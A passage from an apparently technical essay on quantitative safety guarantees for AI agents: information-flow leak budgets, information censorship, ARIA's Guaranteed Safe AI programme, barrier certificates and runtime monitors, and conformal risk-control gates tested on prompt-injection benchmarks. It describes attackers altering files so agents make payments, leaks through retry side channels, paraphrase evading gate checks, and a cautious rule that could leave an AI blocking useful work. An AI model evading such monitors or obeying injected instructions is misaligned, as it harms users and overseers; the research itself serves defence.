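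The factor of 2^b looks like the e^ε of differential privacy, but it offers much less protection for small secrets. Whether Alice has diabetes is a single bit, so one exact answer reveals it completely, whereas a count with noise at ε = 0.5 leaves an attacker who began with even odds far from certain. Bits also lack differential privacy's square-root saving, because exact answers have no random errors to offset one another. The assistant could add noise to its answers. If it answered truthfully only 52.5% of the time, it would release less than 0.002 bits per answer, but its answers would be too close to random for a task such as deciding whether to book a meeting.

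Accounting for these bits is at an early stage. *L3M* (2026) proposes a meter that limits the total leak to the amount of protected data the agent has received or the amount it has sent out since, whichever is smaller. An agent that reads 64 confidential bytes and then sends two 50-byte messages has leaked at most 64 bytes. The meter's developers have not yet built it. Garby and colleagues wrote a version of the exception that allows only a fixed list of n values, but left a formal proof of the log₂ n limit to future work.

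*MNC* (2026) tested a cumulative budget for the private information that agents share with one another. Loosening the budget to 1.0 raised task success from 42% to 57%, while leakage to the most effective attacker rose from 0.012 to 0.048 on the paper's scale. Doubling the budget to 2.0 raised leakage to 0.062 with no further gain in task success.

The exceptions that matter most may be too large for a budget measured in bits. To pay a bill, an agent has to copy an account number from an untrusted document, and the number could be almost anything. When Garby and colleagues removed their agent's ability to make such exceptions, the share of banking tasks it completed fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 65% to 54% with another. But both successful attacks on their agent used one of these exceptions. The user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker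 had changed the file.

A budget also has to include unintended leaks. If CaMeL's rules block a program, CaMeL retries with code that doesn't track labels. Whether the rules blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can leak a bit. Garby and colleagues point out that enough attempts could leak the whole secret.

### Knowledge that has no label

Labels work for data from a known source, such as Alice's record, but what a model learned in training has no label. A model can also spread harmful knowledge over many answers that each look harmless. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposes information censorship, a limit on the total harmful information those answers reveal.

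Take a question whose answer the model's provider wants to keep from people, and let A be the set of forbidden answers to it. Write p(a) for how strongly someone believes answer a at first, and p(a|h) for how strongly they believe it after seeing the model's responses, h. The leakage is the average, over the responses the model might give, of

Σ p(a|h) · log( p(a|h) / p(a) )

where the sum is over the answers in A. The logarithm is similar to the privacy loss, but the sum leaves out permitted answers, so the provider isn't penalized for making someone more confident in one of those. A system provides (k, ε)-information censorship if the leakage is at most ε for any k queries and any starting beliefs in a specified collection. This ε is a limit on average leakage, so its values aren't comparable with those in differential privacy.

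Glukhov and colleagues prove a composition theorem for a system that handles each query without using earlier ones. If each response leaks at most ε, k responses leak at most kε plus a term for how much the responses depend on one another. This extra term, which basic composition in differential privacy does not have, is zero if the responses are independent once the true answer is fixed.

Glukhov and colleagues also describe a way to meet the limit, adapted from randomized response. The provider returns the model's real response with probability t and a blank one otherwise. If a real response could leak at most L, setting t = ε/L keeps each query's leakage within ε. For example, suppose L is 2 and the provider wants 20 independent responses to leak at most 1 in total. Each may then leak 0.05, so t is 2.5%. Honest users also get a blank response 97.5% of the time, and the researchers prove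 that the system's usefulness falls by the same proportion.

A cleverer method could do better, but they prove that every method limits what an honest user can learn. The limit is tightest when the user's question is close to a forbidden one, so it could affect a chemist much more than someone asking about poetry.

This guarantee is weaker than differential privacy because it holds only for the starting beliefs in the collection, so the provider has to decide in advance what attackers might already know. To set t, the provider also needs to know L, the most that any response could teach any of these attackers. A clinic's count clearly has a sensitivity of 1, but it is hard to see how anyone could calculate L for a large language model.

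### What a permitted email can still do

The proof for the office assistant covers only which records an email was made from and who receives it. An email to Alice made from her record alone can still give her the wrong balance or threaten her with legal action. Whether a permitted email does harm depends on what happens after she reads it, and proving anything about that would require a model of the world outside the mail system.

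The proof also relies on the labels being correct. Suppose 1 in 10,000 customer records lists another customer's email address. The rule then lets the assistant send those records to the wrong people, because the labels list those people as permitted readers. If the assistant emails 20 customers in an episode, about 1 episode in 500 will include a misdirected record, which is twice the company's risk budget of 1 in 1,000. The risk grows with each email even though the theorem is true, and to reduce it the company would have to check its address list.

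## Certificates from a model of the world: Guaranteed Safe AI and the ARIA programme

An AI that runs an electricity grid raises the same problem as the office assistant's emails, because whether it causes a blackout depends on the weather, the power stations and millions of customers. Proving anything about such outcomes requires a mathematical description of how the world responds to the AI's actions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed basing AI safety on such descriptions. David Dalrymple also set up a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, to develop the idea.

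Proponents of Guaranteed Safe AI start their case from the limits of testing. Tests can find unsafe behaviour, but they can't show that none remains. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safety precautions within a day.

### Three parts, for a controller that balances a grid

Suppose an AI controller keeps a power grid's frequency near 50 Hz by setting how much power generators and batteries supply. If supply falls short of demand, the frequency drops, and a large enough drop causes a blackout. To give this controller a quantitative guarantee, its developers need a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

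The world model gives the probabilities of what happens next for each state of the grid and each command. The state might include demand, wind output, the charge in the batteries and which lines are working. The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety. It can also give a range of possibilities where nobody knows the probabilities. Engineers may not know how likely it is that a million people will boil a kettle after a football match, but they can require the guarantee to hold for any number up to two million. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5. A black-box simulator trained on data is at level 1, a model that experts have fully audited is at level 3, and one proved to follow from the laws of physics is at level 4. A single system can mix levels, with a strict model of its generators and a looser one of its customers.

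The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. For the grid, it might require at most a 2% chance that the frequency leaves the range from 49.5 to 50.5 Hz in the next 1,000 seconds. A controller could meet this by cutting off a town whenever demand rises, so the specification also has to limit disconnections. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a specification may have to be very accurate if the AI is good at optimizing, because measures that normally track harm can stop doing so once a system optimizes for them.

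The verifier uses the world model to check the controller against the specification, and produces evidence that others can inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 10 and count only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. Level 8 is testing with a known limit on how much remains unchecked, and level 9 is a proven upper bound on the probability of failure. A few hundred lines of code can check a proof, though finding it may need a powerful AI.

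### One certificate in full

A common kind of proof uses a function V that gives each state of the system a number, roughly measuring how close it is to danger. Engineers call V a barrier certificate or a supermartingale certificate, after the mathematical term for a random quantity that never rises on average. It has to meet three conditions:

1. V is never negative.
2. V is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
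3. From every state, the average value of V after one more step is at most its current value plus c, where c is zero or a small positive number.

If V starts at V₀, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is then at most

V₀ + cT

*Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani, 2018) states this result for systems that move in discrete steps. We can prove it by freezing each run as soon as it becomes unsafe, so that V stops changing. Each step raises the average of V by at most c, so after T steps the average is at most V₀ + cT. V is at least 1 in every run that became unsafe and at least 0 in the others, so the fraction of runs that became unsafe is at most the average of V, and therefore at most V₀ + cT.

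With V₀ = 0.001, c = 10⁻⁵ and T = 1,000, the bound is 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011, or 1.1%.

Here is a simple grid with these numbers. Let x be the difference between the frequency and 50 Hz, and suppose that the controller removes 1% of this difference in each one-second step. Random changes in supply and demand then move the frequency by an amount with mean zero and standard deviation 0.00158 Hz. Take V = (x/0.5)², which reaches 1 when the frequency is 0.5 Hz off. After one step, the average of V is 0.98 times its old value plus 10⁻⁵, which is (0.00158/0.5)². So the third condition holds with c = 10⁻⁵. If the frequency starts 0.0158 Hz off, V₀ is 0.001.

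If the disturbances follow a normal distribution, the true risk is far lower than 1.1%. But the proof uses only their mean and variance, so it also covers a grid where disturbances are usually tiny and occasionally large.

If c is zero, the bound is V₀ however long the system runs. *Formal Synthesis of Stochastic Systems via Control Barrier Certificates* (2019) gives this version for systems with a controller. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025) traces the unlimited-time bound to Ville's inequality, a classic result about supermartingales. V = (x/0.5)² doesn't meet this stricter condition for the grid, because V is zero when the frequency is exactly 50 Hz and any disturbance then raises it. Jagtap and colleagues allow a positive c because disturbances in many real systems never die away.

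The result resembles a composition theorem because it turns a condition on single steps into a bound for a whole run. Its proof, like that of the privacy filter of Whitehouse and colleagues, relies on a quantity that never rises on average. The controller, like the analyst in that setting, may react to everything it has seen, because the third condition covers every state.

Checking that condition is easy for a one-line formula but hard for a neural network controller, because the software has to cover infinitely many states. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains neural networks to serve as certificates with hard guarantees, but this is practical only for systems with up to about five variables. A second method in the same paper handles larger systems, but its guarantee is only statistical. Britain's grid will have to integrate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries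 over the next decade, according to *ARIA SAGEflex*, the page of a project on controlling such devices. Engineers can summarize all these devices in a few variables, such as total demand, but the summary adds another possible source of error to the model.

### When the model is wrong

The certificate proves something about the real grid only if the model is right. Suppose the model is slightly wrong, with a total variation error of at most η per step. Its probability for any event in the next step is then within η of the real probability.

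We can cap V at 1 without breaking any of the three conditions. Changing the probabilities by η can then raise the average of V by at most η, because V always lies between 0 and 1. So the allowed rise per step goes from c to c + η, and the bound becomes

V₀ + (c + η)T

The error adds Tη to the bound. If η = 0.001 and T = 1,000, it adds 1, which brings the bound to 1.011. Every probability is at most 1, so this bound rules nothing out.

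Dalrymple and colleagues give a slightly tighter formula for a similar case. If a controller satisfies its specification in the model, and the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, the controller satisfies the specification in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 37%, so the probability of failure could be as high as 63%.

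η would have to be at most 10⁻⁵ to add no more than one percentage point to the grid's 1.1%. Records alone can hardly establish a bound that small. Estimating the probability of even one common event with a standard error of 10⁻⁵ takes about 2.5 billion observations, or 79 years at one per second, and the grid would have to stay the same throughout.

Differential privacy has a similar term, δ. If the model's error is η in total variation, the real and modelled probabilities satisfy the differential privacy inequality with ε = 0 and δ = η, and the deltas add up from step to step. The square-root saving of advanced composition doesn't help, because it needs a limit on the ratio of the two probabilities. If the model leaves out an event, such as a fault in an undersea cable, the ratio is infinite.

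But a clinic that publishes noisy counts can make δ zero without modelling its patients or its attackers, because the clinic itself generates all the randomness in the proof. A grid operator's proof would also have to account for the weather, which the operator doesn't control. Caps on the likelihood ratio between two policies and proofs about where data can go also avoid the need for a world model, but neither can bound the risk of a blackout without a trusted controller to start from.

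Engineers can protect the guarantee by making the model deliberately pessimistic. Suppose something also pushes the frequency up or down by as much as b Hz each second, in an unknown pattern. In the simple grid, the worst case adds about 201b² to c. For b = 0.0002 the bound rises from 1.1% to 1.9%, and for b = 0.001 it rises to 21%. The guarantee covers many more possible worlds, but a model that is too pessimistic makes the bound too weak to use.

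### Watching for a wrong model

A grid operator can also watch for signs that the model has failed and switch to a backup controller, as Dalrymple and colleagues recommend. But V sometimes rises by chance even when the model is right, so a single rise is weak evidence that the model has failed.

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a betting game. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and repeatedly bets that V will rise by more than the certificate allows. If the certificate is valid, these bets cannot make money on average, so the monitor's wealth is a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, so a monitor that goes off at 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm, however long the system runs.

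The monitor has no equally general guarantee of catching a real failure in time. Giacobbe and colleagues tested three ways of choosing the bets, based on all past observations equally, on recent ones, or on ones from similar states. The table shows how many of 50 runs set off an alarm and, where at least half did, the median delay, measured in observations.

| Change to the system | Observations that violate the certificate | All past data | Recent data | Similar states |
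|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building loses 8% of its heating | 25% | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Building loses 12% of its heating | 38% | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Water tanks, more frequent bursts | 11% | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
| Linear controller loses 5% of its force | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Linear controller loses 20% of its force | 100% | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

Even the fastest of these took a median of 732 observations to raise an alarm, so in a run of 1,000 steps most of the danger would already have passed. A monitor is more useful for a controller that runs for months while its model slowly gets worse. It would not help much against one sudden event that the model left out.

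### Reasoning over many models

An AI could also consider many world models at once. Yoshua Bengio, who co-authored the Guaranteed Safe AI paper and whom ARIA named scientific director of its programme, developed this idea with other colleagues in the 2024 paper *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* Each model starts with a weight, and Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the models that best predict the observations. Before each action, the system calculates the probability of harm under every model that is still plausible and uses the highest value.

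The proof uses Ville's inequality again. Let p be the true model's starting weight and w its current weight. Each observation multiplies 1/w by the models' weighted average probability for that observation, divided by the true probability. This factor averages at most 1, so 1/w never rises on average. It starts at 1/p, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/(δp) is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true model's weight therefore stays above δp at every step. If the system keeps every model with at least that weight, then the true one is among them, and the real probability of harm is no higher than the highest one calculated from those models.

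Suppose the true model starts with a weight of 1 in 1,000 and δ is 1%. The system then has to keep every model with a weight of at least 1 in 100,000. The grid controller proposes a command, and three models remain:

| Model | Weight | Probability of a blackout |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.01% |
| B | 9.99% | 0.1% |
| C | 0.01% | 30% |

The weighted average is about 0.02%, which an operator might accept. The cautious rule uses model C's 30% and blocks the command.

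The advantage over a single model is that δ covers the whole run, so uncertainty about which model is right does not add up over the steps, though any risk in the permitted actions still does. The method requires a definition of harm, exact use of Bayes' rule, and a collection of models that contains the true one. The last is a very strong assumption for something like a national grid. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that exact Bayesian calculation is usually intractable, and hope that neural networks can approximate it more closely with more computing power.

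The rule could also make an AI too cautious to be useful. For example, a model could match the true one on everything observed so far but wrongly predict that a command nobody has ever used would shut down the whole grid. No observation can count against this model until someone tries the command, and the rule forbids trying it unless the model started with a very low weight.

### Objections and replies

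The most common objection is that the world is too complex to model. Andrew Dickson argues in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that proofs are about symbols in a model and that nobody can measure something like a human body precisely enough to apply the conclusions to reality. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this, writing that even with perfect physics, we could not tell whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells.

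They have three replies to the wider objection. One is that a model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by the right amount. This is correct, but the grid example shows how quickly a guarantee can weaken to nothing. Another is that any safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't make the resulting number accurate.

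Their boldest reply is that an AI that can carry out complicated and dangerous plans must predict the world well, so good enough models must be possible. I expect such an AI to build much better models than people can. However, a plan can succeed with a model that is right about the main course of events, whereas a guarantee of 1 in 1,000 needs a model that is right about rare events.

Critics can also doubt that anyone could write an adequate specification. "Harm" is vague, and whether a chatbot's advice harms the person who follows it depends on many facts about that person. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need some kind of formal goal, and that many useful tasks have simple specifications. For example, a DNA synthesizer could come with a proof that it will not make certain pathogens. This reply works well for narrow machines but much less well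 for a general assistant.

The effort of writing proofs was a serious objection in 2024, when even simple properties of software took scarce experts a long time to verify. That objection is much weaker because AI has become better at finding proofs. People now mainly have to get the specification and the assumptions right.

### What ARIA did with £59 million

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, set out the programme's original aim of building a "gatekeeper", an AI that lets another AI act only within proven limits. He hoped to demonstrate a gatekeeper in at least one narrow field, such as balancing a grid or managing clinical trials, where full use would be worth billions of pounds. His larger, political hope was that rival developers might agree to use the most powerful systems only with such guarantees if they could see that AI of this kind would be profitable and not too slow to arrive.

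The programme had three areas, and each was meant to answer a doubt:

- *Scaffolding* would build languages and tools for models, specifications and proofs, to answer the claim that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world.
- *Machine learning* would train controllers with proven bounds, to answer the claim that they could not compete with ordinary AI. ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single organization for this.
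- *Applications* would put the results to use, to answer the claim that nobody would adopt them. ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million to about ten teams in a first phase and planned £8.4 million for a second.

In November 2025, shortly before applications for the £18 million closed, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area and moved the money to the tools. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the latest general models had all exceeded his expectations, so he expected many of the abilities he had planned to fund to arrive anyway. He already thought it more likely than not that no team would win the award.

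ARIA then dropped the second phase of applications and moved its focus to cybersecurity. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved the idea that developers might keep high-risk AI from open release. That undercut the plan to offer gatekeepers as a safer alternative to general chatbots. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became technical advisor.

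In the new *Safeguarded AI* thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with software that attackers can't break. Ammann points to an earlier American programme, HACMS, in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. By December 2026, ARIA was inviting teams, on its *Safeguarded AI* page, to build security software with machine-checked proofs, working in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacks the results.

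ARIA made the move mostly because of urgency, but it also makes the modelling problem much easier. People designed the programming languages and chips that software runs on, so a model of them can be close to exact. A proof about a firewall still depends on assumptions about hardware and attackers, but not on assumptions about the weather or customers' habits. Whether anyone can prove a useful bound for an AI acting in the wider world is a harder question that remains open, and ARIA has postponed its most direct test of that question.

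Projects from the earlier phase have produced useful groundwork. SAILS, a team working on medicine supply chains, interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of the processes they described, and is working on tools with industrial partners. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024), partly funded by ARIA, applies neural networks to certificates like the one for the grid. This work is still a long way from the original plan of a gatekeeper running real infrastructure with a proven bound.

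### Compared with doing nothing

Both versions of the thesis allow a specification to limit harm relative to what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. For example, if a storm would have cut off a village's power anyway, the outage doesn't count against the AI controlling the grid. This baseline resembles the one in differential privacy.

The comparison is harder to make for an agent. A clinic designed its mechanism, so it can calculate the probability of any published count with and without Alice's record. The grid's operator sees only what happened after the controller acted, and needs the world model to estimate what would have happened otherwise. An error in the model therefore affects both sides of the comparison.

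Doing nothing is also a poor baseline for some jobs. Without balancing, the grid would soon fail, so almost any blackout would have happened anyway, and nearly anything the controller did would meet the specification. The existing control system would be a better baseline. In the original thesis, Dalrymple favoured applications with an existing controller, so that researchers could measure a new one's performance against it.

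## Calibrating a risk budget on recorded episodes

A company that can't model its customers and attackers may still have thousands of records of what its agent did. Conformal risk control, the method behind conformal policy control, uses these records to choose a safety setting that keeps average harm within the risk budget, α. It doesn't require a model of the world, and a company can also use it to decide when to stop an agent.

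### One threshold

Before the office assistant takes an action, a separate program, the gate, scores the action from 0 (safe) to 1 (dangerous). If the score is above a threshold, the gate stops the episode and hands the task to a person. A higher threshold lets the assistant do more work but also more harm.

Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *G-CARB*, call their rule for choosing the threshold CARB, short for Conformal Agent Risk Budget. The company records n episodes without a gate and notes where each one did harm, if it did. For each possible threshold, it replays the records and counts the episodes in which harm happened before the gate would have stopped them. If this count is H, the company uses the highest threshold for which

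(H + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 492 recorded episodes and a risk budget of 5%, H can be at most 23, because 24/493 is 4.87% and 25/493 is 5.07%. The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next episode as harmful. Even if no recorded episode is harmful at the chosen threshold, the result is therefore 1/493, or about 0.2%, so 492 records are too few to certify a smaller budget. The office assistant's budget of 1 in 1,000 would take at least 999 records if none is harmful at the chosen threshold, or 1,999 if one is.

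### Why the rule works

The proof assumes the recorded episodes and the next one are exchangeable, which means every order of the 493 episodes is equally likely. Independent episodes are exchangeable if the agent, its tools and the mix of customers and attacks stay the same. The steps within an episode can depend on one another in any way.

1. Put the next episode together with the 492 recorded ones. Let λ* be the highest threshold at which at most 24 of the 493 are harmful.
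2. The company's threshold allows at most 23 harmful episodes among the 492, so at most 24 among all 493. It is therefore no higher than λ*.
3. Raising the threshold can only let an episode run for longer, and harm stays on the record once it has happened. So if the next episode is harmful at the company's threshold, it is also harmful at λ*.
4. λ* depends on which 493 episodes there are, but not on their order. Since the next episode is equally likely to be any of them, the probability that it is harmful at λ* is at most 24/493, or 4.87%.

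Only the last step uses exchangeability. An attacker who has studied the gate can make the next episode much more likely to be harmful than the recorded ones, and the proof then fails.

A budget of 5% also permits a lot of harm, since the company could expect about 50 harmful episodes in the next 1,000. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the guarantee is an average over both the calibration data and the new case, so a company with unlucky records can exceed the budget. If the thresholds are finely spaced, roughly one company in 20 would choose a threshold with a true harm rate above 6.5%.

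The average includes the episodes that the gate stops, which count as harmless if it stops them in time. If a gate stopped 80% of episodes at the first step, the company would still meet its budget even if a quarter of the others were harmful.

### A test on two agents

Yu and colleagues tested the rule on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark used to test FIDES. They recorded 984 episodes from each of two agents, one built on the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and the other on the open model Qwen3-14B. They then split each set in half at random 200 times, each time using one half to choose the threshold and the other to test it.

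A program kept a "harm ledger" for each episode. The program logged an event when the agent carried out an attacker's instruction, such as making a payment, or when a marker planted in private data appeared in an outgoing message or payment. An episode counted as harmful if its ledger had at least one event, even if the agent later repaired the damage. Without a gate, 130 of Qwen2.5's episodes and 221 of Qwen3's were harmful.

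The scorer adds up fixed weights, such as 0.35 for a financial action and 0.52 if it can trace private data to an outgoing action. The G in G-CARB stands for "graph", because the method links records that share an identifier or an exact piece of text. It then passes the scorer only the records connected to the proposed action.

To check whether these links matter, Yu and colleagues also gave the scorer as many earlier records as G-CARB would have chosen, but picked them at random. The table shows the results with these random records.

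| Agent | Risk budget | Harmful episodes | Episodes stopped | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | No gate | 13.3% | 0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 10% | 7.7% | 33.2% | 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 5% | 3.5% | 51.5% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 2.5% | 2.2% | 97.7% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 | 10% | 8.5% | 53.5% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3 | 5% | 4.1% | 99.2% | 0.2% |

G-CARB did about as well as the random selection. At a budget of 5%, the two had the same rates of harm and almost the same rates of stopping. Compared with giving the scorer the whole history, G-CARB increased Qwen2.5's task completion rate by about 10 percentage points at a budget of 5%, and Qwen3's by 8 points at a budget of 10%. But most of this gain must have come from giving the scorer less of the history. An unrelated private record adds 0.10 to the score, and an old piece of injected text adds 0.14, so a long history triggers the gate unnecessarily.

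The average rate of harm stayed within budget in every row, but the gate stopped many more episodes than a perfect one would have. A perfect gate could have brought Qwen3's rate down from 22.5% to 5% by stopping 17.5% of episodes, while the real one stopped 99.2%. The theorem holds for any scorer, but a gate with a poor scorer has to stop a lot of harmless work to meet the budget.

Tracing the data did help in examples built to require it. In a set of 80 leaks and 240 similar but harmless episodes, every gate stopped all the leaks. G-CARB stopped none of the harmless episodes, while the gate given the whole history stopped a third of them and the gate given random records stopped two-thirds. But the links depend on matching identifiers or exact text. With both removed, G-CARB missed every leak. Information-flow labels would have survived such rewording.

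The ledger has a similar gap, since it can miss a leak the agent has paraphrased. Nobody has independently checked the ledger for errors, and the theorem limits only the harm the ledger records. For database queries written by language models, *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) finds that the reported risk depends on which labels the certificate uses.

### Harmful steps, harmful episodes

Suppose every episode has 100 steps, exactly one of which is a leak. A company that calibrated its gate on the share of harmful steps could meet a budget of 1% without preventing any leaks, even though every episode would be harmful.

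Yu and colleagues found the same problem in their recorded episodes. With a budget of 5% for harmful steps, the gate for Qwen2.5 kept the average share to 2.7%, but 13.3% of episodes were harmful, the same as with no gate. For Qwen3 at a budget of 10%, the figures were 4.4% and 22.5%. (This gate saw only the proposed action, so the choice of unit may not explain the whole difference from CARB.)

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) controls risk step by step for agents that operate a phone. A trained model called the Guardian scores each tap, swipe or typed entry, and conformal risk control sets the threshold. If the Guardian rejects an action, a second model decides whether to abort, reconsider or ask the user. The guarantee assumes that the calibration actions and new actions are exchangeable.

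The paper says that a budget of 1% means at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful on average, but its formula divides the harmful actions the gate allowed by all proposed actions, including rejected ones. If the gate rejected half of the proposed actions, up to 2% of those it allowed could be harmful.

On 150 harmful tasks written for the test, CORA had a harm rate of 4.37% and handled 79.8% of tasks correctly. AutoGLM, one of the agents without a gate, had a slightly lower harm rate, 3.58%, but handled only 44.4% correctly. CORA intervened unnecessarily 19.23% of the time on these tasks and 0.42% on ordinary ones. People wrote the test tasks separately from the calibration data, so there is no reason to think the two are exchangeable, and the theorem doesn't cover these results.

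Averages can also hide harm within a single action. Untrusted text may reasonably affect the body of an email but should never determine its recipient. In the data for *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), fields such as recipients and payment accounts made up about 12% of all fields. A budget of 1% over all fields could therefore allow violations in about 8% of these fields.

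In one test, a gate with an overall budget of 10% had a violation rate of only 2.9% but let through every attack on a recipient or account. The proposed method instead gives each kind of field its own threshold and budget. With a 1% budget for recipients and accounts, violations stayed between 0.0% and 0.3% across six models. However, the scorer in this test had the attacker's text, which a real company would not have.

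Each separate guarantee needs enough data of its own. Passwords and other credentials appeared at most 22 times in a calibration set, so the smallest budget anyone could certify for them was 1/23, or 4.3%. Rahman and colleagues pool such rare fields with other high-risk ones, so the rare fields lose their separate guarantees, even though a company might want those guarantees most.

*ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) calibrates on whole runs, as CARB does, but combines the scores of a run's steps to decide whether to accept the run. Step scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 combine to 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.5. The paper proves that checking only the final answer can miss earlier failures. For example, if 2% of runs end in a visibly wrong answer that the system accepts, and another 6% end in an acceptable answer based on the wrong document, checking only final answers gives a failure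 rate of 2%, when the true rate is 8%.

### How much a gate has to withhold

A company may care more about the error rate among the answers it releases than about an average that includes the ones it withholds. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that this requires withholding a minimum share of answers. Suppose a model is wrong a fraction μ of the time, and the company releases a fraction p of its answers with an error rate of at most α. At worst, all the withheld answers are wrong, so

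μ ≤ αp + (1 − p)

and the share withheld, 1 − p, is at least (μ − α)/(1 − α). If the model is wrong 24% of the time and the target is 10%, the company has to withhold at least 15.6% of answers. This holds even if its scorer knows exactly which answers are wrong. A weaker scorer has to withhold more.

Kotte tested six open models on tasks such as answering questions and finding names in text. The certificates were meant to hold with at least 90% probability, assuming that calibration and test cases are independent draws from the same source. Of 716 combinations of model, task, score and strict target, three statistical methods certified only 51, 72 and 80, respectively. Most failed because the model made too many errors to begin with.

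These results concern single answers with a known correct version. The minimum is slightly lower, at μ − α, for a company that counts stopped episodes as harmless. In both cases, the company has to make the agent itself safer if it wants a small risk budget and an agent that still completes most of its tasks.

### One deployment, at every moment

An average over many possible calibrations does little for a hospital whose contract limits errors in its own system. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) considers a hospital that updates its medical assistant every week and may release at most 5% of answers that fail an automatic check. Exchangeability doesn't hold because the model keeps changing.

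The method uses the same kind of betting game as the power grid monitor, but here the bets win imaginary money when a threshold appears safe. Each of 15 possible thresholds has its own game. The system may use a threshold once the wealth in its game has grown large enough, and it releases no answers until at least one threshold qualifies. With high probability, the error rate among answers released for this hospital's stream of questions stays below a limit at every moment.

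That limit is α plus one allowance for changes in the model and another for chance. The allowance for chance shrinks as more answers are released, so the guarantee is weakest at the start, when the hospital knows least about its assistant. The theorem doesn't specify a constant in this allowance. If the constant is 1 and the method may fail with probability 10%, the allowance is about 7 percentage points after 1,000 released answers, more than the hospital's whole budget of 5%. It falls to 1 point after about 55,000 answers.

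The method requires an automatic check on every proposed answer, including those it doesn't release. It also assumes that model updates happen only between answers, that a higher threshold never lowers the error rate, and that the model doesn't change too quickly. In tests on eight benchmarks and on models that were still training, it was the only one of ten methods that always stayed within its guarantee and kept releasing answers. A hospital can automatically check a dosage against a rulebook, but few of the office assistant's harms can be checked automatically.

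### Adding up risk across several agents

Large tasks often pass through several agents. Suppose one agent finds a customer's record, another drafts a reply and a third sends it. If their probabilities of causing harm are at most 0.05%, 0.03% and 0.02%, the probability that at least one of them causes harm is at most 0.1%. This is the union bound, and it holds even if the failures are related.

*Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (Shabadi and Alur, 2025) uses the union bound to divide a risk budget among the agents in a workflow. Its algorithm tries different routes through the workflow and ways of dividing the budget, and finds the route with the lowest estimated limit on the worst loss of any agent. The paper proves that this approximation becomes nearly optimal with enough data if the agents' losses are independent. For example, if three independent agents each have a 1% risk, the exact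 total is 2.97% and the union bound is 3%. The algorithm was tested on agents in simulated control tasks, such as navigation.

This is the closest these statistical methods come to the composition theorems of differential privacy. But in differential privacy, the bound on each release holds whatever happened before it, while the drafting agent's 0.03% applies only to the kinds of records that the first agent normally passes on. If the company replaces the first agent, it has to measure the drafting agent's risk again, even though the drafting agent hasn't changed.

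### When nothing has gone wrong yet

A company could skip calibration and test its agent until the company is satisfied. If the probability of harm in each episode is p, the probability of seeing none in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n episodes without harm, the company can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n.

| Risk to rule out | Episodes without harm | Time at 1,000 episodes a day |
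|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 8 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 8,200 years |

With 999 harmless records, CARB could certify a risk budget of 1 in 1,000, but the company could be 95% confident only that the true risk was below about 3 in 1,000. CARB's figure is lower because it limits the average risk across all the sets of records the company might have drawn.

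Engineers met this problem long before AI agents. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight software that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion on a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the expected wait for a single failure is 114,155 years, even with ten copies running at once. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood) similarly concludes that only fairly modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically.

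Finding and fixing bugs doesn't avoid the problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the probability of failure on each input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

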